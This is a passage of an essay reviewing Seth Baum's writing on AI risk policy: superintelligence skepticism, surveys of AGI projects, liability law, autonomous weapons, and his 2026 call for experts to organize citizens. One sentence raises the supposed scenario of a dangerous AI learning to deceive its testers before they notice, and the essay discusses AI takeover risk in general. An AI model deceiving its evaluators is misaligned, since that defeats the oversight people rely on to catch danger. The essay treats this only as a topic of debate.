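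### Talking to skeptics while suspecting some of them

In 2018 Baum also published two papers on superintelligence skepticism, meaning doubt that superintelligence is possible, likely soon, or dangerous enough to deserve attention now. The papers seem at odds with his efforts to find common ground. He introduced them in *October Newsletter* by comparing AI with global warming. He wrote that highly profitable industries drive both risks, but that researchers had studied the climate debate in detail and the AI debate hardly at all.

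Baum's model was the tobacco industry, which set up a research committee in 1954 to make the link between smoking and cancer look like an open question. AI companies could use doubt about superintelligence in the same way to avoid regulation. Academics had a different motive. AI had lost funding before because of inflated promises, so dismissing superintelligence could protect the field's reputation. The paper's examples of skeptics include Crawford, though Baum did not accuse her of an ulterior motive. Elsewhere, he was inviting her to make common cause.

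Baum separated intellectual skepticism, which aims at better understanding, from politicized skepticism, which is public doubt meant to achieve something else. He conceded that the line is blurry, since one remark can serve both purposes and a person's career can unconsciously shape an honest belief. He insisted that mixed motives do not make an inquiry worthless. In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, his Global Catastrophic Risk Institute summary for general readers, he found some political use of skepticism, but far less than on climate change.

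That makes his position coherent. A motive justifies checking a claim carefully but not rejecting it. If a company's chief scientist says superintelligence is fifty years away, the scientist's salary may explain the statement, but only evidence about AI can show whether it is wrong.

Baum's companion paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), is less careful about what it counts as misinformation. It distinguished claims that are clearly false from claims that may turn out to be false. Its example of a clearly false claim was Steven Pinker's statement that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build AGI. A survey had found 45 such projects, including one at Harvard, Pinker's own university. The open cases include whether a dangerous AI would learn to deceive its testers before they noticed that it was dangerous. Bostrom thinks it might, Ben Goertzel thinks the testers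 would probably notice first, and Baum declined to take a side. Yet Baum still counted whichever view is mistaken as misinformation. This is a bad use of the word because it makes one side of every honest disagreement a source of misinformation, and nobody can know which side until the disagreement is resolved.

Baum's advice also combines affirmation with attacks on reputation. He recommended affirming people's motives, for instance by telling AI researchers that their work is impressive before explaining why superintelligence might still deserve thought. He applied the same psychology to his own side, noting that people deeply concerned about extreme risks may be too ready to believe in them. But he also proposed damaging the reputations of people who spread misinformation, and offered the slogan "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI". He warned that such attacks can damage relationships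 and should be selective. Even so, a skeptic who has seen the slogan will find it hard to trust the affirmation.

Suspicion and dialogue are more compatible when people direct their suspicion at organizations with money at stake and discuss what individuals actually argue. Some of Baum's other suggestions fit that pattern. He wanted employees to mobilize against companies that spread misinformation and journalists to cover questions that are really open, such as how far governments should regulate.

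### The dispute in 2026

In 2018, Baum mainly feared that companies would play down superintelligence. In September 2026, Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman instead called for a slowdown because AI might endanger humanity, and critics are now suspicious of such warnings. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) described talk of existential risk as "highly convenient" for avoiding known harms and noted that the warnings came just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing. Baum had suggested that companies might voice concern to look responsible and escape regulation. His distinction also applies here, since executives may benefit from a warning that is true.

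Other critics accept more of the long-term case. In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick says that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse. He objects that this worry crowds out everything else, including policies to encourage AI that helps workers rather than replacing them. He and Baum would disagree mainly about how much it displaces other issues.

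The predicted dates for future AI risks have moved closer. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies are "gambling with our lives". Ball also reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%. Ball rejects this account and argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate. But if Hubinger's estimate is even roughly right, "long-term" is the wrong name for the concern, and there is little time for norms to spread through the field as Baum hoped.

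The shorter timescale also creates new opportunities for agreement. Residents who object to a data center's wastewater and people who fear an AI takeover could both support limits on building more data centers, without agreeing about superintelligence. The alliance might last only until the company installed a better treatment plant, since that would satisfy the residents without reducing the risk of takeover.

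## What policy advice is for, and whom it should reach

In his 2013 Scientific American review of James Barrat's book, Baum complained that the book gave only about half a chapter to solutions. He suggested that people could design safe AI or choose not to design dangerous AI. He expected safe AI to be a huge philosophical and technical challenge, and he thought dangerous AI would probably come first because it is easier to build.

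If he was right about the order, safety research is not enough, because somebody has to hold back the dangerous systems until the safe ones are ready. Baum thought this was possible because "it's in no one's interest for humanity to get destroyed". That is true, but it is weak support for his view. A company that takes a small risk of extinction keeps all of the profit and bears only a tiny part of the expected harm, so the risk can look attractive to each developer even when it is terrible for humanity as a whole. Baum did acknowledge the economic and military pressures behind AI, and he wanted policy to harness them.

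His one concrete suggestion was a ban on high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. He mentioned "a variety of reasons" but listed none. Trading firms pay heavily for machines that act faster than any person can check, so a ban would remove one of the pressures. It would barely affect research at universities and technology companies, though, and a single sentence on trading hardly improves on Barrat's half chapter.

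Baum also ruled out waiting until AI is out of control and then fighting it, because people would have no chance of winning. Governments therefore have to act while the danger is still hypothetical, even though that is when they have the least reason to act.

### Rules for machines that do not exist yet

In 2015, when his Bulletin essay about the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots appeared, Baum called the campaign "a great example of how to confront threats from future technologies". The campaign wants a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision.

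In a passage of the essay that Payne (2015) reposted on the website Robohub, Baum granted that the weapons could reduce the burdens on soldiers. But he worried that militaries might kill more if no individual had to bear the emotional weight of a strike, and that governments might start more wars if fewer of their own soldiers were at risk. Tyrants could also turn the machines on their own people when human soldiers would refuse, and the weapons could malfunction. Better engineering would address only the malfunctions, which is a good argument for rules about how the weapons are used.

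The campaign has turned out to be a discouraging model, because the technology arrived before the treaty even though the campaigners started early and had a clear demand. According to *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* in Issues in Science and Technology, the United Nations has discussed a treaty since 2014, while more than a dozen nations have worked on advanced versions of the weapons and some armies have already used them in combat.

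Baum's other 2015 proposal, made with Trevor White in the Guardian article "When robots kill", relied on existing law. In a follow-up book chapter, *Liability Law for Present and Future Robotics Technology*, White and Baum (2017) argued that liability law, perhaps with minor changes, can handle current and near-future robots. If a factory robot crushes a worker, a court can ask whether the manufacturer built it badly or the employer used it carelessly. White and Baum expected more trouble from robots that merit legal personhood, and so could be liable themselves, and from robots that could cause a global catastrophe.

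The trouble with catastrophe is easy to see in a simple model. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful by making it pay for the harm it does, but no court can collect more than the company owns. If a company with assets A has a probability p of causing harm H, it expects to pay at most

p × min(H, A)

while society expects to lose p × H. A company worth $1 trillion that risks a $100 trillion catastrophe faces only 1% of the expected cost. After human extinction, it would face none. So liability can work well for factory robots and still do very little about an AI takeover, which needs rules that apply beforehand.

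Baum argued for such rules in his May 2018 article for Project Syndicate. He also gave a rare numerical estimate there, putting the risk of an AGI catastrophe in the next hundred years at up to 1%, or possibly 10%. That is 50 to 500 times his figure for a large asteroid. He based the estimate on the pace of research and the strength of expert concern, neither of which measures a probability.

Baum wanted AI developers to talk with policymakers, social scientists and "concerned citizens". Developers would build AI to agreed standards, but they "must not decide alone what those standards will be". He included citizens in his plan eight years before he made them the center of it, but he did not explain how they would join these discussions.

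### Counting the AGI projects

In the same article, Baum recalled that Congress had NASA track large asteroids in the 1990s. His surveys of AGI projects did a similar job for AI, since a government cannot regulate projects it doesn't know about.

For the 2017 survey, Baum searched journals, conference proceedings, project websites and news articles for every active attempt to build AGI. He classified each project by its institution, country, size, military connections, stated goals, work on safety and whether it published its code. He found 45 projects in 30 countries. Some were at companies such as Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent, and others were at universities such as Stanford and Carnegie Mellon or at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Most said they wanted to benefit humanity or advance knowledge, but most were not active on safety, which is the more informative finding because stating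 a goal takes no effort.

The 2020 follow-up, which Baum wrote with McKenna Fitzgerald and Aaron Boddy, found 72 projects in 37 countries. That is 60% more projects than three years earlier, though some of the increase may come from better searching.

Baum called for international standards, led by the main research hubs, because he had found that most AGI research was in the United States, Europe and China, but much of the code was open source, so people could continue the work anywhere. He thought universities could send risky projects to review boards, as they do with medical experiments, and that companies would be harder to govern if AGI research was already making them money.

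The lessons have held up better than the list of projects. In 2017 the three largest projects were DeepMind, OpenAI (then a nonprofit) and the Human Brain Project, a European academic effort that ended in 2023 without producing AGI. Anthropic was founded in 2021, too late for either survey. By June 2026 it was important enough that its call for the world to have an option to pause frontier AI development was among the main items in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

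A count of projects also gives a small university group the same weight as Google. Training a leading model now costs so much that a government can regulate most frontier development by dealing with a handful of companies, which is simpler than a list of 72 projects suggests. Baum's worry about open source is more serious now because some companies release finished models that anyone can run.

### Why Baum turned to citizens

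The surveys were typical of Baum's approach for most of his career. He gave officials and other experts careful information and left the politics to them. In 2014 he spoke about nuclear winter at an experts' meeting of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and he later addressed events hosted by the National Academies and NASA's planetary defense office. A notice for one of his talks, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum by the user aggg, described GCRI as a "nonprofit, nonpartisan think tank".

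In July 2026, the month of the United States' 250th birthday, Baum wrote on his website that his own career had in some respects contributed to the decline of democracy. He had started studying American politics the year before, because he feared that the 2024 election and the Trump administration had raised the risk of both catastrophe and the loss of democracy. His argument runs roughly as follows:

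1. Since about the 1970s, Americans have become more individualistic, more accepting of inequality and less involved in civic life, and their politics has become more corrupt. This has weakened democracy and made catastrophic risks harder to address.
2. Risk experts mostly give politically neutral advice directly to officials.
3. Advice of this kind cuts ordinary citizens out and builds no "political muscle" for pushing back when officials go wrong.
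4. Organized citizens can help elect better politicians, press them to vote for better policies, and create the civic groups needed to carry the policies out.
5. Experts can help citizens choose the right things to fight for.

He concluded that experts like him should help to organize and mobilize citizens.

Columbia World Projects' *What We Learned Over Five Meetings* (2026) independently supports the first premise. It reports that civic associations, congregations, parties and unions have been "hollowed out", and that Americans are "invited to consume politics, not to make it". The participants probably believed this before they attended meetings about saving democracy, but they did not need Baum to persuade them.

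Baum develops the premise in a series of articles on GCRI's website that began in April 2025. In one, he discusses research finding that many Americans think the status quo is already catastrophic, which would help explain why warnings about a future catastrophe don't move them. Another covers the power of moneyed interests to block good policy. In a third, he proposes "democratic welfarism" to succeed both the New Deal, which expanded government in the 1930s, and the market-oriented politics that later replaced it.

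The third premise is the weakest. A briefing for a Senate aide takes nothing away from a voter, and an institute with one core staff member cannot have had much effect on American democracy. The premise is more plausible as a claim about what experts neglect. If thousands of experts and their donors put nearly all their effort into briefings, they have little left for organizing, and officials who lose interest in the advice can ignore it without consequence.

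Baum is also too hard on himself. He had his students write to newspapers, gave conference talks on democracy and technocracy (rule by experts) in 2011 and 2012, and announced a shift toward "public scholarship" at GCRI in January 2023. He returned to an old interest when a government he distrusted took office. His objection to insider advice applies under any president, and he says many of the problems run deeper than Trump, so the timing doesn't by itself show that he would have stayed an insider under a president he liked.

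Cremer and Kemp had already raised part of this in *Democratising Risk* (2021), which called on risk researchers to diversify their field and democratize its policy recommendations. They were concerned with who decides what to recommend, while Baum is mainly concerned with who has the power to get it adopted.

Some philosophers doubt that more democracy would make people safer. John Rawls argued that people choosing principles of justice without knowing their position in society would insist on equal political liberty. Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, reply that such people would also care greatly about avoiding extinction, and that democracy may not always minimize that risk. But *Democratic resilience*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, reports that more participatory societies have tended to recover better from disasters such as large volcanic eruptions,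 although recovering from a disaster is different from preventing one. Baum can leave the general question open, because he needs only the narrower claim that more participation would help in the United States today.

### Four movements

He bases that claim on history. In a June 2026 article in the series, he compares policy advocacy with and without significant citizen participation. This is the right comparison, because a list of successful movements leaves out the failures. His July statement gives three examples of good citizen advocacy and one of harmful advocacy.

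Baum's grandest example is the 1980s campaign for nuclear arms control, which he credits with helping to end the Cold War and thinks may even have prevented a large-scale nuclear war. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* supports the more modest claim that fear of nuclear catastrophe helped mobilize public backing for arms control. About a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, many of them demanding a freeze on nuclear weapons. Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze and still won 49 states in 1984, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles came in 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power. However, Reagan had softened his tone toward the Soviet Union by early 1984, before Gorbachev took power, which is some evidence that the protests mattered. Baum's claim that the campaign helped end the Cold War seems fair, but nobody can check whether it prevented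 a nuclear war.

On climate, Baum says that advocates fell short in the 2010s with a narrow insider strategy and succeeded once they engaged the grassroots. The failure is probably the cap-and-trade bill that passed the House in 2009, after large environmental groups had negotiated with corporations, and then failed in the Senate. Baum had urged newspaper readers in Texas, North Carolina and Pennsylvania to support it. The success is presumably the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which followed years of youth protest. But two senators settled its final terms in private, and in 2025 Congress repealed many of its clean energy tax credits, which casts doubt on whether the movement had built lasting political power.

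Baum's only example about AI is opposition to data centers. He says it is shifting policy and hurting AI companies' business models, and he calls this good. The opposition shows that citizens can affect the industry without waiting for Congress. It is less clear whether this makes anyone safer, since a company that one county turns away can build in another, and a company short of money might cut its safety staff first.

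His harmful example, opposition to nuclear power, is the most instructive of the four. In 1978, Austrians voted narrowly against opening a nuclear plant that their country had already built. In 2015, Baum urged Austria to lead the way on nuclear power and Japan to restart more of its reactors to phase out coal. That January, he had also asked readers to support the Austria Pledge, a diplomatic initiative against nuclear weapons. The public fear that makes a country a leader on disarmament can also keep its nuclear plants closed, and an expert who helps to mobilize that fear cannot limit it to weapons.

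Baum blames the opposition on misperceptions about the risks of different energy sources, and his fifth premise is supposed to address such mistakes. But engineers spent decades explaining those risks, and the movement continued anyway. An AI movement could make a similar mistake, such as blocking useful medical software while ignoring the systems most able to cause a catastrophe.

Baum's list of successes also leaves out the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It was citizen advocacy against a dangerous use of AI, and he had once held it up as a model.

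### What insiders can still do

Advising officials works best when the problem is technical and nobody powerful loses if it is solved. Congress, for example, ordered asteroid tracking without a mass movement demanding it. Tech Policy Press credits governments, scientists and public health organizations with the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. But the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program, which shows that insiders can get an agreement without the means to enforce it.

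The US government's 2026 voluntary framework for AI companies is a better test, because powerful companies do have something to lose. President Trump signed an executive order in June that set up voluntary evaluation of frontier models and early access to them, Transformer reported. Such an order is much faster than legislation, and experts are good at designing technical work like evaluation. Baum co-wrote a 2021 paper on certification as a way for outsiders to learn whether AI developers meet important standards.

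However, the framework is voluntary, so a company that dislikes an evaluator's findings can stop taking part. The order is a gain for the insider strategy, but the companies control how long that gain lasts.

There is also evidence that officials and companies already have more good advice than they use. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites ratings by the organization SaferAI, in which the best company scores 35% and a company that adopted every good practice already in use in the industry would score 59%. The essay also notes that the government still does not require DNA suppliers to screen their orders, a relatively cheap safeguard that the administration's own AI action plan mentioned. Both examples support Baum's view that someone has to apply pressure. Still, the remaining 41 points would have to come from practices that no company has yet adopted, so research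 remains useful.

In "AI risk and strategy, early 2026", published in April 2026, Baum set out a strategy meant to account for "difficult political realities in the US". Judging by his series on democracy, those realities include the influence of money and the weakness of civic life. He no longer assumes that a sound proposal will find an official willing to adopt it.

His July commentary on recent AI cybersecurity incidents and the American policy response concerns a problem much less suited to citizen advocacy. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges every business that uses software to strengthen its defenses, ideally within months, and recommends that the executive branch work with companies to find and patch the flaws. Few people will protest to get software patched, and civic groups that have declined for fifty years will not recover in time to help.

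Baum still does expert analysis. In August 2026, a month after his statement, he and four colleagues with backgrounds in military affairs and international security published a report on how militaries affect catastrophic risk. He could not do all of the organizing through GCRI, because US law bars charities from supporting candidates. But he can give a union or a tenants' group the kind of help he used to give officials.

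So far Baum has mostly tried to reach citizens by publishing. In October 2025 he launched two YouTube channels, and one early video is about whether the White House is right about bailouts for AI companies. A video may inform someone who is already organizing, but anyone who only watches it is still, in Columbia World Projects' terms, consuming politics rather than making it.
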